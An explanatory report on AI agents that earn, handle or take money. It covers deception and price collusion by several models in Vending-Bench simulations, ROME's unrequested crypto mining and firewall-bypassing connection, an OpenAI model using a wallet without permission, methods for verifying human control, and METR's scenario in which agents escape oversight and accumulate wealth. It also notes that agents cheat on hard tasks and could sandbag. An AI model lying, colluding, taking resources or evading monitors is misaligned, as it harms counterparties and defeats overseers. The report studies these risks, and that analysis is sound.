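Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention for its methods as well as its balance. Inc. reported that it colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds, and exploited another player in a desperate situation. The collusion took place in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. In one case, Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, saving an amount equal to 0.04% of its final balance.

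Later Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6, whereas the only such behavior from Opus 4.8 was price-fixing, which it did less often. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a return to deception. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

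Claude Opus 5 reached a balance of $11,182 in the summer, a record at the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented competing bids and paid only $8.54 in refunds. According to TechFeed, it also broke 11 agreements with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, it didn't tell Kimi for a week, during which Kimi lost out to cheaper competitors.

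Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard. It multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
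|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
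| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

### How much the instruction explains

The prompt instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its final bank balance and states that nothing else counts. The scoring does not reward honesty. A person playing a board game with these rules would probably bluff too, and most players would not mind. The agents' conduct is also weak evidence that the models want money for its own sake. Opus 5 started a wholesale business that nobody had suggested, but it did so to increase its balance, as instructed.

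But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so deception wasn't necessary for a high score, and Opus 5.5 repeatedly turned down cartels that Opus 5 would have joined. These differences must come largely from how the companies trained the models. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but so may its much longer reasoning at its highest setting, which made the software condense its memory more than twice as often.

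The models may also have lied because they knew that the people involved were not real. The philosopher Henry Shevlin told Sky News, for *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), that models now have a good idea of when someone is testing them. He thought the public was less likely to encounter such scheming, because companies give models more safety training before release. In its own audit, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson replied that nobody has established that a model can tell a simulation from reality as reliably as a person can tell a video game from reality.

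Petersson's caution seems justified, because agents have also acted deceptively outside simulations. Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, wrote to real officials in its colleagues' names, and Gemini 4 Neon put false birth dates on real forms. Those were different models, so the cases don't show that Opus 5 would cheat a real supplier.

Andon Labs could test whether the prompt causes the lies, at fairly low cost, by running each model with the present prompt and again with an added sentence telling it to keep its promises and obey the law. If the lies disappeared, the original instruction would be the main cause, and businesses would have an easy fix. If they continued, the problem would be much more serious.

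### ROME: mining that nobody requested

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an agent model, mainly for programming tasks. The team trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. ROME's code ran in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep an agent from reaching other systems.

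*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how the developers discovered the problem:

1. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.
2. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning, at irregular times and in several training runs.
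3. The developers compared the times of the alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.
4. The model's logs showed that it had itself started the actions that caused the traffic.

ROME mined cryptocurrency on graphics chips meant for training. In mining, a computer performs calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for a chance of new coins. In another instance, ROME opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the firewall. No prompt asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

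The incident became widely known in March 2026 through the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The agent's code reached beyond its sandbox, but "freed itself" overstates what happened, because the model ran on separate servers and the team did not report that the model had copied itself anywhere. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

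It is also doubtful that ROME gained any money. The team's account of the incident mentions wasted computing, higher costs and legal risk, but doesn't mention any coins being earned. Mining software sends its earnings to whatever wallet address it is given. If ROME had copied an address from an example online, any coins would have gone to a stranger, and ROME would not have had the private key needed to spend them.

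The firewall recorded the traffic independently of the training logs, which makes the team's account more credible. But ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, and the team did not say how many episodes involved mining, so it is unclear whether the mining was a rare accident or a recurring behavior.

### Exploration or a plan

The team calls the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is a little confusing because an instrumental action is a means to an end, and mining cryptocurrency doesn't help a program pass its tests. It would leave less computing power for the training.

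The mining may have come from reward-driven exploration rather than a plan to get rich. Reinforcement learning depends on a model trying many different things, and a model trained on a large part of the internet will have encountered mining scripts. Over enough attempts, it may run one for no particular purpose. The irregular timing supports this explanation, because mining should have become more common during training if it was being rewarded, and the team found no clear pattern. A plan to build up wealth would also have needed somewhere to keep the money after each episode ended, and the team reported no sign of one.

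Alibaba lost the use of its chips whether or not the agent intended to take them, and a firewall has to stop the traffic regardless of intent. Accidental mining can also become more frequent during training. If an episode that includes mining happens to pass its tests, reinforcement learning may make the whole sequence of actions more likely, including the mining.

The reply is convincing on security. Nobody had given ROME a wallet, card or budget, so a spending cap would have been useless. The developers needed limits on computing and network access, and Axios reports that they tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

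The agent's reason for mining matters a great deal, though, for predicting what future models will do. An agent that runs a mining script at random will probably do it less as training improves, while one that mines because money is useful may get better at it and learn to avoid the firewall. The evidence so far fits random exploration better. The wallet address in the mining software would be another useful clue. An address copied from a public example would suggest imitation, but a new wallet whose key the agent had saved outside the sandbox would be much harder to explain as an accident.

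## How to check whether a human is in control

ROME's developers found out what had started the mining by matching the firewall's alerts with the model's logs. People outside a project can rarely do this. When a company announces that its agent bought or sold something, they usually see only the result, which would look the same if an employee had done the work. The company may also gain if they believe the agent acted alone. Prosecutors allege that one founder raised tens of millions of dollars by passing off human work as automated.

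### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete the checkout on any retail website with a single tap. According to its marketing, AI picked the right size, entered the billing and shipping details and confirmed the purchase. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

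The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), from a parallel civil case, describes how Saniger allegedly hid this from investors. One investor's employee tried the app, and the purchase went through. When the employee asked how often a human had to get involved, Saniger replied that the success rate was between 93% and 97%. He had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so workers would complete those orders promptly. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told him on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

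A successful delivery doesn't show whether a person or software placed the order. Speed would have been better evidence, because Saniger had claimed an average processing time of ten seconds, and a person needs much longer. A tester could have placed five orders from email addresses that Nate did not recognize. If software really handled 93% of orders, the chance that all five would need a person was less than two in a million (0.07⁵), unless the tester happened to choose unusually difficult websites. This test would have become less useful in the fall of 2021, when Nate began to use simple bots for some purchases, because speed can't distinguish AI from an ordinary script.

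Nate closed in January 2023, after a news report had cast doubt on its use of AI, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment. The fraud charges remain unproven. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026, *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as still in their early stages and listed the next status conference in the criminal case for November 5. It called the matter the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement.

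### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Nate allegedly hid its workers from customers. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, users posed as agents, and the operator had no way to detect them. Moltbook's operator claimed 1.5 million autonomous agents in early 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents per person.

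Some of the most famous posts were fakes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared one that called for private spaces where humans could not watch the bots. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Someone else looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist, Fortune (2026) reported.

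Even an honest operator could not have vouched for the posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz obtained credentials that would have let him post as any agent on the site, and he could also edit any existing post. He told the Associated Press (carried by Fortune, 2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written something. As with an agent's wallet, anyone with a copy of the credentials for its website account can act in its name.

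People also had a lot of influence over the posts that bots did write. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review calling them "more puppetry than autonomy", and a developer saying that nothing on the site happened without explicit human direction. The developer's remark overstates human control. A person has to set up the agent and write its prompt, but an agent that runs on a timer can then post a hundred times without further instructions.

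### TEE_HEE: giving an account to a sealed program

On October 29, 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project linked to the crypto research group Flashbots, launched a bot on X called TEE_HEE. They wanted to prove that nobody, including themselves, could post in its place. Nous Research cites Truth Terminal as a bot that lacked such proof. Its operator may have passed on the model's words faithfully, but nobody else could check because he controlled its account and wallet. A promise to forget the password would not have helped, since people cannot forget on purpose and nobody could verify that they had.

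The developers' solution was a trusted execution environment, or TEE. This is a sealed part of a processor whose running program and secrets the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. TEE_HEE ran in one made by Intel, and it took over its accounts as follows:

1. The program generated the private key of a crypto wallet inside the sealed hardware. It never sent the key to any outside service.
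2. The developers gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password and replaced the old one with it.
3. It logged in to X, changed that password in the same way and linked the X account to the email address that it now controlled.
4. It removed the linked phone number, disconnected all other apps and logged out every open session. A developer could have used any of these to get back in.
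5. The hardware produced a signed certificate stating which program was running and which X account it had taken over.
6. The program obtained an access token from X, which let it post without operating a browser. It then posted every 30 minutes.

The fifth step is called remote attestation. The certificate contains a hash, a short code computed from the program's files, and changing a single character in those files changes the hash completely. The developers published their code so that anyone could compute the hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. If they had secretly added a line that emailed them the password, the hashes would not have matched. The certificate also carries signatures that trace back to Intel, so the developers could not simply have written it themselves.

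In practice, the comparison was harder. *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a guide from Phala, the company that supplied the underlying software, explains that the hash covered a configuration file naming the program. The developers could not publish this file because it also contained access keys for other services. Phala's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the hidden file has the right hash and names the right program without revealing the rest of it. Outsiders still had to trust that the rest contained nothing that changed the bot's behavior.

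They also could not yet rebuild the operating system from its source code and get exactly the same files. They could inspect the finished files for a back door, but that takes far more skill than reading source code. In the certificate that Phala decodes, two of the three entries that should record how the operating system started contain only zeros. Another part of the certificate may cover the same files, but the guide doesn't explain the zeros.

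### What the certificate proves

If the hardware works as intended, the certificate shows that only a known program held the new passwords when the hardware signed the certificate. Together with the published code, it also shows that the wallet key never left the machine. None of the other crypto projects described so far offered the public evidence this strong at launch, except perhaps Spore.fun, which used the same kind of hardware two months later.

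The certificate does not show whether developers shaped the agent's goals. A developer could write an instruction such as "praise my coin" into a program, seal it and receive a valid certificate. People could check TEE_HEE's public code for such an instruction, but they could not learn from the code what a language model had learned in training, which can influence its posts just as much. Sealed hardware also doesn't stop developers from launching an altered successor, as Spore.fun's developers did when they patched later generations of their agents.

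TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the sealed hardware. The program sent prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models, and posted the replies. Someone at OpenRouter or at the company running the model could have altered a reply without invalidating the certificate. The developers acknowledge that they relied on OpenRouter's honesty, although by their own standard every part of an autonomous agent should be tamper-proof.

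The arrangement was also limited to seven days, after which the program was to print the account's passwords in a log so that the developers could recover the account or pass it to another AI. A post from the second week could therefore have come from a person. During the first week, the developers could not steer TEE_HEE, but they could have stopped it by shutting down the one machine that ran it. Ayrey could both steer and stop Truth Terminal. X could presumably also have suspended TEE_HEE's account.

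Sealing an agent also does not protect it from persuasion. If Freysa had run in the same hardware, the player who persuaded it to release the prize pool would have succeeded just as easily, because the program would have been working as written.

Thirty-four minutes after the developers announced TEE_HEE, someone created a memecoin called TEE, and Phala reports that its paper value reached $45 million. The certificate and the code can show that the sealed program did not create the coin, but they contain no information about what the developers did on their own laptops. Phala's claim that the attestation data make it easy to verify that the coin had no link to the bot or its developers is therefore right only about the bot. Nous Research stated that the bot was not affiliated with any token, and there is no evidence that this was false, but people had to take its word for it.

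### Keeping a secret from the machine's owner

All of this depends on the hardware. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on Flashbots' forum, discusses two recent attacks on it, WireTap and Battering RAM. The attacks affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, and both required physical access to the machine. The post puts "attacks" in quotation marks because the manufacturers never promised protection against someone who can open the case.

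That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a server and worries about remote hackers. It is a bigger problem for checking an agent's independence, because the person under suspicion is the developer, who may own the machine. Most developers instead rent a machine from a cloud company, so they don't have physical access to it. Outsiders then have to trust the cloud company's staff not to break in or help the developer do so.

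A successful attack could reveal an agent's password. It could also extract the secret key that a chip uses to sign its certificates, which would let the attacker issue a convincing certificate for a program that was not running on that chip. Phala acknowledges this when it writes that nobody can fake a certificate "unless the TEE is considered broken".

The chip itself could also have a back door added during manufacturing. To guard against this, the forum post suggests publishing chip designs, having several laboratories examine random samples, and splitting a system across chips from different manufacturers so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

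The post's main argument is that today's weaknesses reflect low demand for security more than any limit of the technology. SGX once had a protection against replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds old data back into memory, but it slowed the chip down and was dropped. Most buyers will give up only a few percent of performance for security, so chipmakers design within that limit. The argument is plausible, though its author is working on more secure hardware and so has a stake in it. Better chips also won't make a certificate from 2024 more reliable.

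### Could intervene, or did intervene

Whether a human can intervene depends on who has access to the agent, which is a separate question from whether anyone did intervene. The choir treasurer in the earlier example could freeze the agent's card whenever she liked. If she never does, and never tells it what to buy, the agent has still made every choice itself.

Nous Research blurs this distinction when it writes of an AI without such a certificate that "it's not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet". An agent on an ordinary server may run for months without anyone interfering, even though its owner can't prove it with a certificate. Someone testing whether a model is good at running a shop only needs to know that nobody helped it. Sole control matters more to someone who is about to send an agent money and fears that its developer will take the money.

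It is also dangerous if no human can intervene. Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen when it began to send invoices to strangers, and AIXBT's operators moved the keys after the theft to protect the remaining funds. They could not have done this if the agents had had sole control. So if a developer proves that an agent is fully independent, this also shows that nobody can correct its mistakes.

A better design would let people stop the agent but not steer it. The sealed program could accept a single command from outside, "stop", and publish a notice whenever someone used it. Outsiders could confirm from the code and the certificate that the program accepted no other outside commands. TEE_HEE's power plug was a crude version of this design.

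An agent with real money would also need a way to preserve its funds at shutdown, because switching off the machine might destroy the only copy of the wallet key and make the money unreachable. Before shutting down, the program could send its balance to an address chosen in advance. That address should probably not belong to the person with the stop button, because that person would then profit from pressing it.

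### Logs, timing and observers

Most operators don't use sealed hardware. The available evidence then mostly concerns what people did, not what they could have done.

A decision log is most useful when it records everything the agent received, including messages from its operator, and every action it took. Bottleneck Labs published such logs for its seven agents, but none accompanied Luna's public defense of its own autonomy.

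The operator keeps the log and can delete entries or give instructions somewhere the log doesn't cover. Publishing a hash of each day's log that evening would at least prevent anyone from secretly rewriting it later. A second company's records would help more. For example, if the log shows 400 requests to the model in a day and the model provider's bill shows 700, 300 are missing from the log.

Nate seems to have had a suitable record all along. Prosecutors allege that an internal dashboard showed the automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. If an investor had asked to see the dashboard and been refused, the refusal alone would have been a warning sign.

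A blockchain ledger can sometimes provide evidence that a developer is controlling an agent's wallet, but it can't prove that the developer isn't. If an agent's server is down from 2:00 to 4:00 and a payment leaves its wallet at 3:00, somebody else probably has a copy of the key, unless the agent scheduled the payment beforehand.

The timing of an agent's activity can also suggest whether a human is in control. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts about every 30 minutes, with a typical deviation of 3 minutes, scores 0.1. Someone who prompts an agent by hand might leave gaps of 2, 5, 8, 45 and 240 minutes, for a score of about 1.5. The study treats scores below 0.5 as consistent with an agent running on its own schedule.

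The method is clever but can easily give the wrong answer. A person who writes ten posts on Sunday and queues them at regular intervals will look automated. An agent that replies whenever someone mentions it will look irregular, even if nobody has intervened for weeks. TEE_HEE's half-hourly posts would get a very low score, but so would posts from a script with no AI.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) also cites timing as a sign that people triggered most of the posts, since activity on the site peaked during North American and European business hours. This is suggestive, but an agent running on a laptop that its owner opens at nine every morning would produce the same peak even if the owner typed nothing.

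How much independent observers can check depends on their access. Wiz could count the people behind Moltbook's agents because it got into the database, while ordinary visitors saw only the posts. Nate's investors saw the product in use, but at times and from accounts that the company knew about. The clerks at Luna's shop are better placed than a visiting journalist because they see what happens on ordinary days, but they work for the company whose claims they would be checking.

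Some kinds of faking would take a lot of work to keep up on a live broadcast as long as the Agent Village's, which has been streaming for well over a year. But the operator chooses what to broadcast, and somebody could change an agent's instructions off screen. Viewers might also miss a brief intervention on screen in hundreds of hours of video.

| Method | What it can establish | How someone could fake or defeat it | Case |
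|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which program holds the keys, and that nobody else does | Break into the chip, or alter the replies of a model that runs elsewhere | TEE_HEE |
| Complete decision logs | What the agent was told and what it did | Delete entries, or give instructions outside the log | Bottleneck Labs' trial of seven models |
| Ledger analysis | That someone with the key approved each payment | Sign by hand with a copy of the key | Spore.fun |
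| Timing analysis | Whether activity follows a regular schedule | Queue human work at regular intervals | Moltbook |
| Outside investigation | Who controls the accounts, if the investigator can see internal records | Restrict access | Wiz's review of Moltbook |
| Test purchase | That the service works, and how fast | Recognize the tester and have workers ready | Nate |
| Live broadcast | What happened on screen | Intervene off screen | The Agent Village |

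## Comparing the cases with scenarios of AI accumulating wealth on its own

AI safety researchers worry about an agent that earns its own money, keeps it where no human can reach it, and spends it on running more copies of itself. Stopping such an agent would be much harder than freezing a payment card. None of the documented cases comes close to this full scenario, but several come close to parts of it, so it is unclear how reassuring they are.

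### The scenario

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4 in 2023. In November 2024 it published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents form a large population that no human controls. In this scenario, a model gets outside its developer's control, for instance because somebody steals its files. Its copies earn money, buy computing power to run more copies, and spread them across hidden sites so that the authorities can't shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking over 5% of the fraud in which criminals trick companies by email into paying them.

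Andon Labs came to the same question by running businesses. In September 2026 it explained why it was opening Pion, the platform behind its shop and café, to other people. According to PaPoo's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), a Japanese summary of the statement, the company had spent about two years asking when AI systems would be able to acquire real-world resources by themselves. Its simulated vending machine began as part of a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as large-scale phishing. Andon Labs thinks well-supervised agents could make goods cheaper and start new kinds of business. But a misaligned AI could spend its earnings on goals its developers did not intend.

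The company also accepts that many unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. It is opening Pion anyway, to learn from many more industries than it could enter by itself. PaPoo objects that a public tool won't go only to researchers, that somebody could use it to automate fraud, and that the plans for monitoring are still abstract. These objections are fair, especially since an AI could accumulate wealth without any desire for money, if a person told it to get rich and then left it unsupervised.

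### Five steps

Both versions of the scenario depend on the same steps. The table pairs each with the closest observed case.

| Step | Closest case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Get a first sum | Truth Terminal asked for money in public and got $50,000 in bitcoin | The developer controlled the wallet |
| Hold it where nobody can take it back | TEE_HEE created its wallet key inside sealed hardware | The developers could switch off the machine, and they had limited the arrangement to seven days |
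| Earn more than it costs to run | Spore.fun's first agent rented its own servers and still had $114,072 after five months | Customers for something other than a memecoin |
| Avoid notice | ROME opened a connection that could have let someone get around a firewall | The firewall raised the alarm, and ROME had no known money to hide |
| Turn money into computing or influence | Automatons bought servers with stablecoins | Evidence that they had earned the money, and a host that couldn't turn them off |

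Different agents took these steps, and in most cases people had set the agent up to take that step. An agent in the scenario would have to take all five by itself. RepliBench tested some of the necessary skills, but separately and in an artificial setting.

According to a report by Grigera Naón, quoted in Huffman's *This is How AI Gets Physical* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an internal research model had used a crypto wallet without permission. The model needed to pay fees to test an app on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. The tokens had little real value, so the report's headline about a "rogue" agent that "robbed" a wallet exaggerates the incident.

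The OpenAI case is still more relevant to the scenario than ROME's mining. The OpenAI model spent the tokens because doing so helped it finish its work, whereas mining did nothing for ROME's tasks. The theoretical worry is also about an agent that takes resources as a means to some other end. But the model took only what one task required, and nothing in the report suggests that it tried to keep a reserve.

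The evidence on avoiding notice is harder to interpret. McKay (2026), in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*, reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Meta's agent Muse from moving clients' money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a weekly count of the agents that the firm detects and rejects. The count has never reached the hundreds, but it can't include agents that the firm failed to detect. Bonk relays reports, attributed to sources at several banks, that agents were already getting into accounts without authorization. However, Wurster was worried about clients handing over their passwords, which is very different from an agent having a secret account of its own.

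### What the money would buy

Huffman points out that an AI doesn't need a body if it can pay people to act for it. Luna has done this on a small scale, hiring clerks and a muralist with Andon Labs' money.

Computing power is harder to buy. Most of the agents in these cases relied on a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to run the model, and that company can close the account. An agent could avoid this by running its own copy of a model. Suppose the files of a leading model take up 5 terabytes even after compression. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the agent would need at least 63 of them. At $2 an hour for each chip, the bill would be about $3,000 a day. The same chips could run many copies at once, which would spread the cost, but the agent would need a lot of money to start. A smaller model that anyone can download would be much cheaper to run but probably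 worse at earning money.

An AI inside a company that develops AI might not need money, because it could take over the company's chips without a wallet or customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examines "rogue deployment", in which agents run inside such a company without its permission. The record of what agents do with money is little evidence of how likely this kind of takeover is.

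### What an agent must earn in a day

An agent without premises or staff pays its own way if

m × S − A − C > 0

where S is its daily sales, m is the share of each sale left after the direct costs of the product, A is advertising and C is computing.

A trial by Bottleneck Labs, in which seven agents tried to make money for up to 72 hours, gives a realistic value for C. AI companies charge by the token, meaning a fragment of text rather than a crypto token. The seven agents read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million, at a cost of about $2,800, or roughly $10 per million. Each agent averaged about 560,000 tokens an hour, which cost $5.56, or $133 a day. A busier agent would cost more, because most of the seven were idle for much of the trial and the company stopped two of them early.

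If product costs and advertising both grow in proportion to sales, the agent needs daily sales of $133 divided by the share of sales left after paying for both. The last column assumes orders of $63, the average for Claude Fable 5.2 in MMM-Bench.

| Share of sales left after product costs and advertising | Daily sales needed | Orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $267 | 4.2 |
| 20% | $667 | 10.6 |
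| 5% | $2,667 | 42 |
| Zero or less | No amount is enough | None |

Fable's businesses, which averaged 0.7 orders a day each, belong in the bottom row. They spent about $2.45 for every dollar of sales, not counting computing costs. If that ratio had held, selling more would have increased the loss. An agent in this position has to find customers more cheaply or charge more before growth can help it.

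Freelance work needs no advertising budget, but the known fees are tiny. In September 2026 the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted that an agent "about 12 days old" had emailed him looking for paid work to cover its token budget. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, describes writing to this agent, Pip, and paying it $8 for an article. At $5.56 an hour, that would run an agent for 86 minutes. Bronsdon was buying out of curiosity, like many customers of the Stockholm café, and few people will pay for a second article about an agent's life.

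Cheaper models would lower the threshold. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) reports a price drop that, if repeated, would cut the $133 to $2.67. An agent that did one small job a day could then survive. But the saving may not last. If prices fell by 98% and bills still tripled, companies were using about 150 times as many tokens (3 / 0.02). Agents get better results by reading and thinking more, so they tend to use up the savings.

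Competition would also make it hard for an agent to accumulate wealth on its own. If running a capable agent costs $2.67 a day, everyone else can run one too, and a business that any agent could start won't keep its margins for long. An agent on its own would need some advantage, possibly from breaking the law, over people who use the same model legally and have a bank account and a good reputation.

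### What follows from the losses

The losses are a good reason to think the scenario is remote, and better evidence than a simple count of failures, because the agents lost money despite a great deal of help. Andon Labs signed the leases, employed the staff and presumably topped up the café's account when it ran low. At Anthropic's office, people bought the stock and stopped illegal deals. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents bank accounts, email addresses and a way past CAPTCHAs. An escaped agent would have to manage without its helpers and hide from them, so these results should overstate how well it would do. People also held the keys or could turn off the machine in every case with good records.

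The people who helped the agents also held them back, so this argument is overstated. Bottleneck Labs voided all 50 of Qwen's invoices to strangers, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The invoices totaled $12,350, an average of $247, and a single payment of that size would have covered nearly two days of computing at the rate above. Some of those who paid would surely have demanded refunds.

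Andon Labs' shop also had high rent, human staff, and a requirement that customers buy by telephone, all of which an agent in hiding could avoid. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the telephone isn't technically necessary, and that Andon Labs requires it so that people experience buying from an AI. A shop in an expensive neighborhood is a hard way for anyone to make money, and an agent trying to support itself would be unwise to choose one.

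The average result could also be misleading if agents can copy themselves. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 agents go broke and one earns enough to start a new copy every month. If each copy does equally well, there will be 1,024 of them after ten months. Growth would soon slow because copies selling the same thing would compete with one another. But the scenario requires only one such success, and a trial of five businesses per model would probably miss it.

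### What follows from the progress

The opposite inference rests on how quickly the agents have improved. The best average balance on Andon Labs' simulated vending machine rose from about $5,500 to $15,500 in less than a year. The real machine at Anthropic's office sold metal cubes below cost early on, but later rarely had a loss-making week. Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that he no longer thought humans could run it much better. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded after MMM-Bench that leading models could not yet run a profitable business alone but were getting close.

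Public tests leave out much of what a misaligned agent might do. MMM-Bench banned unsolicited sales messages, and no responsible company will let an agent commit real fraud to see how much it makes. An AI that had successfully hidden its wealth also wouldn't appear among the documented cases, because these involve agents whose operators wanted publicity or whose mistakes came to light.

The improvement is real but may not carry over to an agent operating on its own. The simulated machine always has customers, whereas the businesses in MMM-Bench failed because they had trouble finding them. At the office shop, some of the gain may have come from new tools that people built for the agent. An escaped agent would have to build its own tools or rent them from a company that might ask who it was.

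Andon Labs also has an interest in optimism, because it sells a platform for AI-run businesses. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs* includes the company's prediction that by 2027 AI models will be useful without the software that firms now build around them, except for safety protocols. To its credit, the company keeps publishing losses that make its product look bad.

Agents would also face obstacles in making money from crime. In the trial of seven models, spamming soon got Qwen's emails blocked and led to a public complaint about Grok. Agents would have to compete with human fraudsters, who have experience and can use the same models. METR's estimate shows how much money there is in email fraud, but a 5% share of it is an assumption. An annual income of $200 million would pay for about 4,100 agents at $133 a day each, so much smaller shares would still be a concern.

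The argument from concealment is correct but incomplete. An empty list is weak evidence that nothing is hidden, and its strength depends on how likely investigators would be to find a hidden fortune. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that such a fortune exists. Finding none should lower that estimate to 1.1% if investigators would have found it 90% of the time, but only to 8.2% if they would have found it 20% of the time.

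The lack of documented cases of AI accumulating wealth on its own doesn't make hidden cases more likely, because finding none is at least as likely if none exist. An agent that earned $133 a day could easily go unnoticed among millions of small online sellers. Thousands of agents would need large amounts of computing, and their payments would pass through cloud companies, banks or a public ledger. So finding no cases is very weak evidence against small hidden sums and somewhat stronger evidence against large ones.

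### From supervised agents to misaligned ones

Nearly all of the evidence comes from agents that were more or less trying to do what their operators asked. Whether the evidence from an agent's failure also applies to a misaligned agent depends on why the first agent failed.

The failures of skill in these cases should mostly also occur when an agent tries to accumulate wealth on its own. Mona forgot what it had ordered, and Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made. An agent that can't keep accurate accounts would struggle to keep a second, secret set. This doesn't apply to an agent that fails on purpose so that people will underestimate it, which researchers call sandbagging. Nothing in these business trials suggests sandbagging, and it would be an odd choice for a model whose operator was about to publish the ranking, but a trial that measures only profit couldn't rule it out.

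Failures that came from restraint shouldn't carry over to a misaligned agent, which could drop its scruples. In MMM-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service and Fable wouldn't lie about a birth date. But there is little evidence that an agent without such scruples would earn more. Gemini 4 Neon made up birth dates and had the worst average loss of the three. Qwen and Grok spammed strangers and got no money from them. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, and Petersson told Sources that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its round against other agents by charging less. Dishonesty may earn more for more capable agents, or over a longer period in which a fraud has time to work.

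Good behavior under supervision is the weakest evidence from these cases about how AI would act if it accumulated wealth on its own. Andon Labs saw none of its vending machine agents seek power for its own sake, but people were reading the agents' messages. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra had never done so. This large improvement shows that a more capable model doesn't have to be less obedient, but it is less reassuring because some models can tell when they are being tested.

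80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers a reason other than greed for a model to start collecting resources. Developers reward models for aggressively solving hard problems, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent with this habit might take computing power or money because its task was difficult, as the OpenAI model did with the test tokens. This is more plausible than an AI that wants to be rich, but it would probably lead to many small thefts that end with the task. To build a growing fortune, an agent would need a goal that lasts longer than one task, and none of the cases shows an agent acquiring such a goal by itself.

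### Observations that would narrow the gap

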